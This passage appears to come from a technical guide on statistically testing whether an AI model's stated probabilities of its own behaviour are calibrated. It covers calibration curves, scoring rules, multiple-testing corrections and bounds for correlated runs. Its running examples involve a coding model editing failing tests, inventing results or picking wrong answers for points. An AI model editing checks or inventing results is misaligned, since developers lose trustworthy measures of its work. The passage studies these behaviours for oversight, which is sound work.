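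Some evidence suggests that Spiegelhalter's test is weak at detecting miscalibration. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that when a classifier's calibration was deliberately spoiled, the test gave higher p-values than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which sorts predictions into groups and compares observed with expected counts in each group. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers*, simulated 10,000 datasets per scenario and found that Spiegelhalter's test rejected correct models almost 0% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and so missed real errors too.

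However, they tested each model on the same outcomes they had fitted it to. Fitting forces the errors y − p to sum to zero, so the statistic varies less. A self-prediction stated before the runs is not fitted to the outcomes, so their result is weak evidence of how the test performs on self-predictions.

A developer who doesn't trust the normal approximation can simulate the test instead. A computer draws each outcome at random using the probability the model stated for it, then recalculates the statistic. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often the simulated statistic is at least as extreme as the observed one. This works for any statistic, provided the runs are independent, because the null hypothesis fixes the probability of every outcome.

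### Calibration curves

A calibration curve, or reliability diagram, plots how often the predicted behaviour occurred against the stated probability. Calibrated predictions lie near the diagonal, so the plot shows where on the scale the predictions go wrong. If the model uses only a few round numbers, each can have its own point. Otherwise, the usual method is to sort the predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plot one point for each bin.

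A calibration curve can depend heavily on how the predictions are binned. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016, and got very different curves with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins. They recommend isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the stated probability rises. The algorithm sorts the predictions by stated probability and merges neighbours whenever the observed rate goes down. For example, if a model states 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% for four situations with equal numbers of runs, and the observed rates are 0%, 40%, 20% and 60%, the algorithm merges the middle two and gives both their average rate, 30%.

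Even if the predictions are calibrated, the curve can stray from the diagonal by chance. Dimitriadis and colleagues simulate outcomes from the stated probabilities and draw a band around the diagonal where the curve would usually fall if the predictions were calibrated. The band assumes that the cases are independent, or at least exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter.

Researchers often reduce the diagram to one number, the expected calibration error. This is the average absolute gap between stated and observed rates across the bins, weighted by bin size. Even perfect predictions have a positive error on average, because observed rates vary by chance. If a bin has ten independent runs and the stated and true rates are both 50%, the average gap is 12 percentage points.

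*Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) describes an alternative without bins, which sorts the runs by stated probability and keeps a running total of y − p. In the example with 10% and 90%, the total rises to about 20 by the end of the first set and returns to about 0 by the end of the second. The errors cancel out in the final total, but they can be detected from the peak.

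### Regressing outcomes on stated probabilities

A regression can summarise the pattern with two numbers. The usual form works with log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)):

log-odds of the behaviour = α + β × log-odds of the stated probability

Calibrated predictions have α = 0 and β = 1. If the true odds are always twice the stated odds, β is still 1 but α is ln 2, or 0.69. A stated 10% then corresponds to a true rate of 18%, and a stated 50% to 67%. If the slope β is between 0 and 1, the predictions are too extreme, and if it is above 1, they are not extreme enough. In the cancelling example, α and β are both 0 because the behaviour is equally likely whatever the stated probability.

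A likelihood-ratio test checks α = 0 and β = 1 together. It takes the logarithm of the probability of the observed outcomes under the best-fitting line and under those two values, then doubles the difference. For a large sample of calibrated predictions, the result exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time. In the cancelling example, with 25 edits in each set of 50, the result is 102.

Ebrahim and El-Kotory point out that this test detects only straight-line departures from calibration. If true rates are higher than stated at both ends of the scale and lower in the middle, the fitted line can still look nearly perfect. Fitting a polynomial instead can detect this pattern but requires more data. The regression also can't use stated probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, because their log-odds are infinite, so the developer has to decide beforehand what to replace them with.

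### Scoring rules and the noise in a measured rate

A scoring rule gives each prediction a penalty based on what happened. The rule is proper if stating the true probability minimises the expected penalty, and strictly proper if nothing else does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper. For a true rate θ and a stated probability p, its expected value for one run is

θ(1 − p)² + (1 − θ)p² = (θ − p)² + θ(1 − θ)

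The second term on the right doesn't depend on p, so the best choice is p = θ. The logarithmic score, −ln p if the behaviour occurs and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, is also strictly proper, but its penalty is infinite if the prediction is 0% and the behaviour occurs. The absolute error |y − p| isn't proper. If the true rate is 35%, a prediction of 35% has an expected penalty of 0.455, while a prediction of 0% has an expected penalty of 0.35.

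A low Brier score doesn't establish calibration, because the score also depends on how predictable the behaviour is and how well the predictions separate the cases. Dimitriadis and colleagues split the score into miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. They measure miscalibration by replacing each prediction with the rate from the isotonic curve and calculating how much the score falls. In the cancelling example, replacing every prediction with 50% lowers the score from 0.41 to 0.25, so miscalibration is 0.16. Discrimination is 0, and the remaining 0.25 is uncertainty.

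*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) warns against replacing predictions with raw observed rates when every stated probability is different. If each probability has only one run, its observed rate is just that run's outcome, so the whole Brier score counts as miscalibration.

When each situation has several runs, it is natural to compare the stated probability with the observed rate g. But g is itself noisy. Over m independent runs it has mean θ and variance θ(1 − θ)/m, so the expected squared gap is

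E[(g − p)²] = (θ − p)² + θ(1 − θ)/m

With five runs per situation, the noise can be larger than the error that the developer wants to measure:

| True rate | Stated probability | Squared error of the prediction | Noise from five runs | Expected squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0% | 20% | 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 |
| 35% | 10% | 0.0625 | 0.0455 | 0.108 |

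The perfect prediction in the first row scores worse on average than the third row's prediction, which is wrong by 20 percentage points. Without a correction, models whose behaviour hardly varies from run to run can therefore have an unfair advantage in comparisons.

The developer can remove the noise by subtracting an estimate of it:

corrected squared gap = (g − p)² − g(1 − g)/(m − 1)

The divisor is m − 1 because g(1 − g) is, on average, only (m − 1)/m times θ(1 − θ). This makes the corrected value an unbiased estimate of (θ − p)². In the example where Claude Opus 4.7 stated 0.92 and the observed rate was one in five, the correction lowers the squared gap from 0.518 to 0.478, so noise explains little of that error. If the model had stated 0.2, the corrected value would have been −0.04. Negative values are normal for an unbiased estimate, and replacing them with zero before averaging would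 bring the bias back.

The correction needs at least two runs per situation. To limit the cost, Zeng and colleagues used only one run per prompt when they compared 18 models. However, they also report how much better each model's predictions score than a constant prediction, which for questions about rates is the model's average observed rate. Both are scored against the same noisy outcomes, so subtracting one score from the other almost cancels the noise term.

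Blandfort and Pawar measured some rates from as few as eight runs. Their average signed difference needs no correction, because chance errors in g average out to zero. Their average absolute error includes noise, so with eight runs, even a perfect prediction of 50% misses the observed rate by 14 percentage points on average. For correlations, they use simulation to estimate a noise ceiling, the correlation a perfect predictor would reach given the noise in the measured rates. They leave out cases where the noise is larger than the real differences.

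### When the model gives a different number each time

A model may give 5%, 10% and 30% when asked for the same prediction three times. The test result depends on which answer the developer uses. For 7 edits in 20 runs, the one-sided p-value is 0.00003 against a stated 5%, 0.002 against 10%, and 0.39 against 30%. The developer should therefore decide beforehand how many times to ask and how to combine the answers.

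The average is a reasonable choice, and here it is 15%, with a p-value of 0.02. Under squared error, the average of several answers can't do worse than the answers do on average:

average of (pⱼ − θ)² = (p̄ − θ)² + variance of the answers

If the true rate is 35%, the three answers have an average squared error of 0.052 and their mean has a squared error of 0.040. The difference of 0.012 is the variance of the answers. But a test of the mean evaluates the averaging procedure, and a user who asks only once will get a less reliable number. To evaluate single answers, the developer can score each one separately and average the scores, but comparing three answers with the same 20 runs doesn't provide 60 independent runs.

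Blandfort and Pawar found that repeated answers to the same question were fairly stable, with a split-half reliability of 0.8 to 0.95. Changing the question can still move the average prediction a long way. When they added a description that named the behaviour as picking a wrong answer for points, one Gemini model's average prediction fell from 75% to 0%. Averaging over repetitions can't remove an effect of the wording, so a developer who wants a prediction that holds across wordings has to average over several of them, chosen in advance.

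### Testing many behaviours

The developer may also want a separate verdict on each of 20 behaviours, such as editing tests, deleting files or inventing results. If all 20 predictions are calibrated and each independent test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a prediction miscalibrated, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0025 for 20 behaviours. This limits the chance of one or more false rejections to 5%, however the tests are correlated. If a model predicts an edit in 10% of runs and makes one in 7 of 20, the p-value is 0.0024, just below the threshold. Five edits are no longer enough to reject the prediction, and if the true rate is 35%, the test's power falls from 88% to 58%.

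Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never rejects fewer predictions. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method gives a looser guarantee, that the expected share of false rejections among all rejections is at most 5%. With K tests, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/K, and rejects the k predictions with the smallest p-values. Its guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation.

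With five behaviours, the three methods can give quite different results:

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.038 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Predictions rejected | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening, where the developer will follow up each rejection with more runs. Bonferroni or Holm is safer if a single rejection will be reported as a finding.

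*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows how much correcting for multiple tests can change the results of comparisons between models. In simulations of four equally good models, six uncorrected pairwise tests wrongly found at least one difference 19% of the time, and the Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4%. With six real models and 1,497 shared questions, 5 of the 15 pairwise differences were significant before correction, and 3 were significant after either the Bonferroni or the Holm correction.

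The correction for multiple testing has to count every test the developer tried, including those left out of the write-up. If the only question is whether the predictions are miscalibrated for at least one behaviour, a single joint test chosen in advance avoids the need for a correction, but it won't identify which behaviour.

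## What can be concluded when nothing is known about how the runs are correlated?

The p-value of 0.0024 for 7 edits in 20 runs holds only if the runs are independent. A developer who knows nothing about how the runs are correlated can still bound the chance of 7 or more edits, but the upper bound is much higher than 0.0024.

The limit depends only on the expected number of edits. Averages add whether or not the runs are correlated, so if each of 20 runs has a 10% chance of an edit, the expected count is 2. Now let q be the chance of seven or more edits. Batches with that many edits contribute at least 7q to the average count, and the other batches can't contribute less than zero. So 7q is at most 2, and q is at most 2/7, or 0.286. For a count X in n runs with stated probability p, the general result is

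P(X ≥ k) ≤ np/k

This bound is Markov's inequality. Dividing the top and bottom by n gives the stated probability divided by the observed rate, here 10% / 35% = 0.286. The developer can treat this as a p-value that is valid however the runs are correlated, and it is too large for them to reject the stated probability.

### Runs that reach the bound

Lowering the 0.286 requires a further assumption, because some correlated runs reach it exactly. Suppose that in two out of every seven batches, exactly 7 of the 20 runs, chosen at random, show an edit, and that in the other five batches no run does. Any single run then shows an edit with probability 2/7 × 7/20 = 1/10, so the stated 10% is correct, but the chance of seven edits is 2/7, or about 0.286.

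Banks have a similar problem when they know how likely each loan is to default but not how the defaults are related. Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019), in *Model Risk in Credit Risk*, prove that the number of defaults can have any distribution with the right average, even if the order of the loans carries no information, because one can draw the number first and then choose at random which loans default. They also show that every such distribution is a mixture of simple ones that allow at most two different counts. For 20 runs, each with a 10% chance of an edit, there are 37 of these simple distributions, and the one with counts of 0 and 7 gives the highest chance of seven or more edits. Janson remarks that for dependent yes/no variables "nothing can be said in general", since any bounded count is a sum of such variables.

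The correlation between two runs in this worst case is about 0.24. With perfect correlation, the chance of seven or more edits would be only 0.10, so a moderate correlation can make this result more likely than perfect correlation would.

A process that produces exactly seven edits or none is contrived. A more natural assumption is that some hidden condition, such as which version of the model is running, sets the edit rate for the whole batch, and that the runs are independent once that rate is fixed. The chance of seven or more edits is then at most about 0.19. It reaches that limit if the rate has a 0.22 probability of being about 45% and is otherwise zero. With more runs and the same observed rate of 35%, the limit rises towards 0.286, and is 0.26 with 2,000 runs, because chance variation around the hidden rate matters less.

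### Which predictions the bound can reject

Even if all 20 runs showed an edit, Markov's bound would be 2/20, or 0.10, and it would be the same for 2,000 edits in 2,000 runs. The bound is the stated probability divided by the observed rate, which can't exceed 100%, so the bound can't fall below the stated probability. It is again exact, since perfectly correlated runs reach it.

When runs are independent, the observed rate tends to get closer to the true rate as the number of runs grows, which is called concentration of measure. Ramdas and Manole (2023), in *Randomized and exchangeable improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's inequalities*, point out that this is not guaranteed when the runs may depend on each other in any way, because they could all be copies of one run.

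At the 5% level, Markov's bound can therefore never reject a stated 10% as too low, but it can reject small enough probabilities:

| Stated probability | Edits in 20 runs needed to reject, any correlation | Edits needed if runs are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 4 | 2 |
| 2% | 8 | 3 |
| 5% | 20 | 4 |
| 10% | impossible | 5 |

A single edit refutes a stated 0%, however the runs are correlated. Refuting a stated 1% takes only two more edits when nothing is assumed about the correlation. This is useful for harmful behaviours, which a model may well predict it will almost never show.

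To test whether a high stated probability is too high, the developer can count the runs in which the behaviour did not occur. The expected number is n(1 − p), so the chance of m or more is at most n(1 − p)/m. Suppose the model states a 98% chance that it will report the fault, but reports it in only 11 of 20 runs. The expected number without a report is 0.4, but there were 9, so the bound is 0.4/9 = 0.044 and the developer can reject the 98%. The same method can't show that a stated 10% is too high. Even if none of the 20 runs shows an edit, the bound is 18/20, or 0.90. At the 5% level, no result can reject a stated probability between 5% and 95% as either too high or too low.

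If the stated probabilities differ, the expected count is their sum, and the developer can sometimes get a lower bound than that sum divided by k. Suppose the model states 1% for each of ten situations and 90% for each of another ten, and edits the test in 12 of the 20. Markov's inequality bounds the chance of at least 12 edits at 9.1/12, or 0.76. But at most ten of the edits can come from the 90% group, so at least two must come from the 1% group, where the expected number is 0.1. The chance of that is at most 0.1/2 = 0.05. Bernhard Rüger showed in 1978 that the smallest bound obtained by setting aside the highest probabilities in this way cannot be improved without assumptions about how the runs are correlated.

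### Adding a random number

Ramdas and Manole found that a developer can make Markov's inequality more powerful by drawing a random number. To reject a stated 10% at the 5% level, the ordinary bound requires 40 edits in 20 runs, which is impossible. In their version, the developer multiplies 40 by a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and rejects if the number of edits is at least the product. Seven edits would lead to rejection with probability 7/40, or 17.5%. If the stated 10% is correct, the procedure falsely rejects it exactly 5% of the time, however the runs are correlated.

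This test is equivalent to picking one of the 20 runs at random and, if it shows an edit, tossing a fair coin to decide whether to reject. So when nothing is known about the correlation, the test has no more power with 20 runs than with one. If the true edit rate is 35%, its power is 17.5% for any number of runs.

Ramdas and Manole's other improvement requires that the order of the runs carry no information, which the developer can ensure by shuffling them. Markov's bound then still holds for the chance that the observed rate reaches a given level at any point in the shuffled sequence. For a stated 1%, the developer can go through the runs one by one and reject as soon as the rate so far is 20% or more, so a single edit among the first five runs is enough. With two edits in 20 runs, half of all shuffles would lead to rejection, whereas the ordinary bound needs four edits.

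In both versions the verdict depends partly on chance. A developer who didn't like the result could draw another number or shuffle again, a risk Ramdas and Manole acknowledge. Fixing the random seed before the first run would be safer, but two honest developers who chose different seeds could still reach opposite conclusions from the same 20 runs.

### Putting a limit on the correlation

The developer may be willing to assume that the correlation is small without assuming that it is zero. This helps because the correlation determines how much the count varies. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of runs. Each of the n runs has variance p(1 − p), and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs has covariance ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between two runs. So

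Var(X) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If some pairs are more correlated than others, ρ is the average over all pairs. The factor in square brackets is known as the design effect, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) uses it for a model's repeated attempts at the same problem. The design effect grows with the number of runs, so even a small correlation matters in a large batch. For 20 runs at 10%, the variance is 1.8 if ρ is 0 and 5.22 if ρ is 0.1. With 200 runs, a ρ of 0.1 makes the variance about 21 times what it would be without correlation.

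Negative correlation reduces the variance, but ρ can only be slightly negative. A variance can't be negative, so ρ can't be below −1/(n − 1), which is −0.053 for 20 runs. Fontana and colleagues show that runs can reach this limit when np is a whole number. At the limit, every batch in the example would contain exactly two edits.

Cantelli's inequality turns the variance into a bound on the chance that the count exceeds its expected value by a or more:

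P(X ≥ np + a) ≤ σ²/(σ² + a²)

where σ² is the variance of the count. The proof applies Markov's inequality to a square. Take any positive number u. Whenever the count is at least a above its expected value, (X − np + u)² is at least (a + u)². The average of that square is σ² + u², so the chance is at most (σ² + u²)/(a + u)². This is smallest when u = σ²/a, which gives the formula.

Seven edits are five more than expected, so a² is 25. If the runs are uncorrelated, the bound is 1.8/26.8, or 0.067. If ρ is at most 0.1, the bound is 5.22/30.22, or 0.173. Cantelli's inequality holds for any quantity with a known variance, and it can be improved slightly here because a count of edits is a whole number between 0 and n. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2022) describes a formula, published by Endre Boros and András Prékopa in 1989, that gives the smallest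 valid bound for such a count. When all the runs have the same probability of an edit and the same pairwise correlation, some joint distribution reaches this bound exactly.

| Correlation ρ | Variance of the count | Cantelli's bound | Smallest valid bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 0.067 | 0.060 |
| 0.05 | 3.5 | 0.123 | 0.117 |
| 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.173 | 0.172 |
| 0.2 | 8.6 | 0.257 | 0.253 |
| 0.24 | 10.0 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
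| 0.5 | 18.9 | 0.431 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 36.0 | 0.590 | 0.100 |

Cantelli's bound equals Markov's at a correlation of about 0.24. Above that, Markov's bound is lower and assumes nothing about the correlation, so there is no reason to use Cantelli's. The values in the last column fall again after 0.24, but this helps only a developer who knows the correlation exactly. A developer who knows only that ρ is at most 0.5 has to allow for a correlation of 0.24, which gives a bound of 0.286 again.

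Seven edits are too few to reject the stated 10% under any of these bounds, but assuming an upper limit on ρ makes rejection possible in principle. Eight edits in 20 runs would be enough if the runs are uncorrelated, and 12 would be enough if ρ is at most 0.1.

More runs help a great deal if the correlation is zero. With 14 edits in 40 uncorrelated runs, Cantelli's bound is 0.035. But if the developer knows only that ρ is at most 0.1, and the observed rate stays at 35%, the bound never falls below about 0.126, however many runs there are. This is because the variance of the observed rate, p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, approaches ρp(1 − p) instead of zero as n grows. An unlimited number of runs at 35% can bring the bound down to 0.05 only if the upper limit on ρ is below about 0.037. The developer also needs a reason to believe that limit, and can't get one from a single batch of runs, because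 estimating ρ takes several clusters.

### Why uncorrelated runs need not be independent

Zero correlation gives a bound of 0.060, 25 times larger than the 0.0024 given by full independence. The bounds differ because correlation describes only two runs at a time. For yes/no outcomes, zero correlation means that two runs both show an edit with probability p², so any two runs are independent. This is called pairwise independence, and under it three or more runs can still be dependent as a group.

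The standard example, which goes back to Sergei Bernstein, needs only three runs. The first two each have an independent 50% chance of showing an edit, and the third shows one only if exactly one of the first two does. Any two of the runs are independent of each other, but together they determine the third, so the number of edits is always 0 or 2. If all three runs were fully independent at 50%, there would be three edits one time in eight.

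Ramachandra and Natarajan give the tightest bound for pairwise independent runs that all have the same probability. A short argument gives the bound for seven or more edits in 20 runs when each run has a 10% chance of an edit. If X is the number of edits, (X − 1)(X − 2)/30 is never negative, because X is a whole number, and it is at least 1 when X is 7 or more. The chance of seven or more edits therefore can't exceed the average of this expression, which depends only on the mean and variance of X and is 1.8/30, or 0.060.

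A probability of 0.060 is also possible. Suppose a batch contains one edit with probability 0.30, two with probability 0.64 and seven with probability 0.06, and the edits fall in randomly chosen runs. The number of edits has mean 2 and variance 1.8, as it would if the runs were independent. Each run has a 10% chance of containing an edit, and any two runs both contain one with probability 1%. A developer who checked every pair over many batches would therefore find no correlation, but seven edits would occur in 6% of batches instead of the 0.2% expected if the runs were independent.

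The bound is lower if larger groups of runs are independent. Ramachandra and Natarajan show how to calculate it by linear programming, which here searches over all distributions of the number of edits that have the required averages. If any three runs are independent of each other, the chance of seven or more edits is at most 0.023, and if any four are, it is at most 0.011. Either would justify rejecting the stated 10%. But it is hard to think of evidence that would show that any three runs are independent without showing that all 20 are. Knowing how the runs were produced is a better reason to assume independence than finding no correlation between pairs.

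*Hoeffding's inequality for sums of weakly dependent random variables* (2015) covers other intermediate cases, including one where a graph shows which runs may depend on each other. Janson proves that the Chernoff bound, 0.011 in the example, still holds if the runs are negatively related, which roughly means that an edit in one run never makes edits in the others more likely. For example, suppose a model always edits the test in 10 of 100 situations and never in the other 90, and the developer draws 20 situations without repeats. Each draw that produces an edit leaves fewer such situations for the other draws, so edits in those become less likely. Negative correlation between every two runs is not enough for this result, for the same reason that zero correlation isn't enough for independence.

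### Independent clusters

Often the developer can't say how runs of the same task are correlated but has good reason to treat different tasks as unrelated. Suppose the model states 10% for each of 20 unrelated failing tests, and the developer runs each one ten times. The developer treats each test's ten runs as a cluster, calculates the observed rate in each cluster, and averages the 20 rates.

If the predictions are calibrated, each cluster's rate has an expected value of 10%, however the runs inside it are correlated. The rates are independent of each other and lie between 0 and 1. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that the Chernoff bound holds for averages of such quantities as well as for yes/no outcomes. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, restates the result. The formula is the same as for independent runs, with the number of clusters in place of the number of runs and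 the average of the clusters' rates in place of the observed rate. (If the stated probabilities differ between clusters, p is their average.)

In the proof for independent runs, each run contributes a factor of 0.9 + 0.1 × exp(t). For a cluster with rate z, the curve exp(tz) lies on or below the straight line from 1 at z = 0 to exp(t) at z = 1. The average of exp(tz) is therefore at most 0.9 + 0.1 × exp(t), the same factor as for one run. The two are equal only when every cluster has a rate of 0 or 1, so the worst case is a cluster whose runs are copies of each other.

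With an average of 35% against a stated 10%, the bound depends on the number of clusters as follows:

| Independent clusters | Bound |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.042 |
| 20 | 0.011 |
| 30 | 0.001 |

Fourteen clusters are enough to reject the stated 10% at the 5% level. With five, Markov's bound of 0.286 is slightly tighter than the cluster-based bound. Unlike Markov's bound, the cluster-based bound shrinks towards zero as the developer adds clusters, because it assumes independence, though only between clusters.

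Treating correlated runs as independent can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose the developer runs each of ten tests 20 times and finds 70 edits in the 200 runs. A binomial test that treats the runs as independent would give a p-value below 10⁻¹⁹. If nothing is known about the correlation within each test, the developer can only show that the p-value is at most 0.10, and so can't reject the prediction. This is because the model might always edit some of the tests and never edit the others, in which case the 200 runs contain only ten independent outcomes.

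Bentkus improves modestly on Hoeffding's bound, and his bound needs only a binomial calculation. He shows that the chance is at most e (about 2.72) times the binomial tail for m independent runs. For 20 clusters this gives 2.72 × 0.0024 = 0.0065, compared with 0.011 from Hoeffding's bound. For ten clusters, an average of 35% corresponds to 3.5 edits, so we interpolate between the binomial tails for 3 and 4 edits and get 0.081 instead of 0.10.

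The number of runs per cluster doesn't appear in either bound, but extra runs can still increase the test's power. With 20 clusters, Hoeffding's bound rejects a stated 10% when the average rate is 30% or more. If the true rate is 35% in every cluster and all the runs are independent, the average reaches 30% about 75% of the time with one run per cluster and about 94% with ten. If the runs in each cluster are copies of each other, the extra nine don't increase the power. A developer who has a fixed budget and doesn't know how runs of the same test are correlated should therefore prefer more tests to more runs of each.

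## How is correlation between runs measured and allowed for?

Twenty correlated runs estimate a model's edit rate less precisely than 20 independent ones. If ρ is the correlation between two runs, the observed rate over n runs has variance p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. Over m independent runs, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of runs:

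m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the correlation between runs, ρ, is 0.1, 20 runs are equivalent to 20/(1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 6.9, independent runs. Each further run adds less than the one before, and the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 10 here. The effective number reaches half this ceiling after only (1 − ρ)/ρ runs, which is nine in this case (*When More Sampling Hurts*).

| Runs in one cluster | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
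|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.8 | 10.3 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 19.6 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Ceiling | 100 | 20 | 10 | 3.3 |

The ceiling applies to a single cluster. Effective numbers from independent clusters add up, so ten clusters of 20 runs at ρ = 0.1 are equivalent to about 69 independent runs.

For 7 edits in 20 runs against a stated 10%, the normal approximation with an effective number of 6.9 runs gives a one-sided p-value of 0.014. The effective number corrects the variance but not the skew in the count of edits, which is even greater when runs are correlated than when they are independent. A better p-value requires a model of where the correlation comes from.

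### A separate rate for each cluster

The usual model is the beta-binomial. Each cluster has its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and the runs within a cluster are independent given that rate. In the running example, the stated 10% is meant to hold across versions of the coding model, but all 20 runs might use the same version, which would make them a single cluster.

A beta distribution has two parameters, α and β. Its mean is p = α/(α + β) and its variance is αβ/[(α + β)²(α + β + 1)]. Dividing the variance by p(1 − p), which equals αβ/(α + β)², gives the correlation between two runs:

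ρ = 1/(α + β + 1)

To get α and β from the stated probability p and the correlation ρ, the developer sets α = p(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1). A stated probability of 10% and a ρ of 0.1 give α = 0.9 and β = 8.1. Most clusters then have low rates, but about one in 40 has a rate above 35%.

The chance of k edits in n runs is

P(k) = C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, which statistical software provides. In the example, the chance of no edits is 33%, compared with 12% for independent runs. Adding the chances of 0 to 6 edits gives 0.946, so the p-value for 7 or more is 0.054. It was 0.0024 for independent runs, so a fairly small correlation is enough to make the result fall just short of the 5% threshold.

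| ρ | α and β | Effective number of runs | p-value for 7 edits | Edits needed to reject 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 20 | 0.0024 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 9.9 and 89.1 | 16.8 | 0.006 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 1.9 and 17.1 | 10.3 | 0.027 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 and 8.1 | 6.9 | 0.054 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 and 3.6 | 4.2 | 0.090 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.12 | 14 |

The p-value reaches 5% at a ρ of about 0.09. A developer who doesn't know ρ can report this threshold, and readers can judge whether the actual correlation is likely to be lower.

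These p-values also depend on the assumption that edit rates across clusters follow a beta distribution, which is made for convenience. Other distributions with the same average (10%) and the same ρ (0.1) can give different p-values. If one cluster in eight has an edit rate of 35% and the rest have a rate of 6.4%, the p-value is 0.074. If 53% of clusters have a rate of 19% and the others never show an edit, it is 0.036. So even a developer who knows ρ exactly shouldn't read much into the difference between p-values of 0.04 and 0.06.

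### Estimating the correlation

The developer needs several clusters to estimate ρ. Suppose the model predicts an average edit rate of 10% over a large class of failing tests. The developer draws ten tests from the class at random and runs each one ten times. The numbers of edits for the ten tests are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 7, a total of 20 edits in 100 runs.

The standard estimator comes from the analysis of variance, which compares the variation between clusters with the variation inside them. For k clusters of m runs, with observed rates rⱼ and overall rate r, it uses two mean squares:

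MSB = m Σ(rⱼ − r)² / (k − 1)

MSW = m Σrⱼ(1 − rⱼ) / (k(m − 1))

If all the runs were independent with the same rate p, both would equal p(1 − p) on average. Correlation within clusters raises the first and lowers the second. The estimate is

ρ̂ = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (m − 1) × MSW)

In the example, MSB is 0.489 and MSW is 0.129, so ρ̂ is 0.36/1.649, or 0.22. The 100 runs give about as much information as 34 independent ones.

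*Neighborhood clustering of non-communicable diseases*, a health survey in Tanzania, uses this estimator and cites evidence that it works well for yes/no outcomes over a wide range of correlations and cluster sizes. Its estimates are slightly too low on average, according to *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) applies the same analysis to repeated runs of AI agents, counting only configurations with at least three completed runs. A high correlation is desirable there because a single run is then a good guide to its configuration, but it also means that repeated runs add little information about an average over configurations.

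The correlation within clusters can't be estimated in the running example because there is only one cluster, and the formula for MSB would divide zero by zero. The 7 edits in 20 runs could come from a model whose rate is always 35%, or from one whose rate averages 10% but happened to be 35% in this batch. In both cases the runs are independent once the rate is fixed, so every order of the 7 edits and 13 non-edits is equally likely, and no statistic computed from the 20 outcomes can distinguish the two explanations. Checking for correlation between neighbouring runs would detect a rate that drifts during the batch, but not one that all 20 runs share.

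With a few clusters, the estimate can be calculated but is unstable. If the developer leaves out the test with 7 edits, ρ̂ falls from 0.22 to 0.07. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that the estimate is often very imprecise when there are few clusters.

The estimate is even less reliable when very few runs, or nearly all of them, show the behaviour. With no edits, the formula again gives zero divided by zero. One edit in the 100 runs gives an estimate of exactly 0, whatever the true correlation. Two edits give 0.11 if both occur in the same test and −0.01 if they don't, and even if the runs were independent, both would occur in the same test one time in eleven. *When More Sampling Hurts* recommends replacing negative estimates with zero, which is sensible for calculating an effective number of runs, but a zero obtained this way is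 not evidence that the runs are independent.

The developer also can't safely use the ρ of a behaviour with a very different rate. If half of all tests have an edit rate of 20% and the other half have a rate of 0%, ρ is 0.11. If the 20% rate rises to 80%, ρ rises to 0.67, although the same tests are affected.

Software can cause a similar mistake. A logistic mixed model, a common tool for clustered yes/no data, assumes that clusters differ in their log-odds and reports a correlation on that latent scale. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* found that, for clinical events, these latent correlations were much larger than the correlations between the yes/no outcomes. For example, if the log-odds have a standard deviation of 1 across clusters, the latent correlation is 0.23, but at an average rate near 10% the correlation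 between two runs' outcomes, which the formulas here require, is only about 0.1.

Mixed models can also miss correlation that is present. When Mandujano Reyes fitted a linear mixed model to simulated yes/no data with weak clustering, the software estimated the variance between clusters as zero, which reduced the model to an ordinary one without clusters.

### Clustered standard errors

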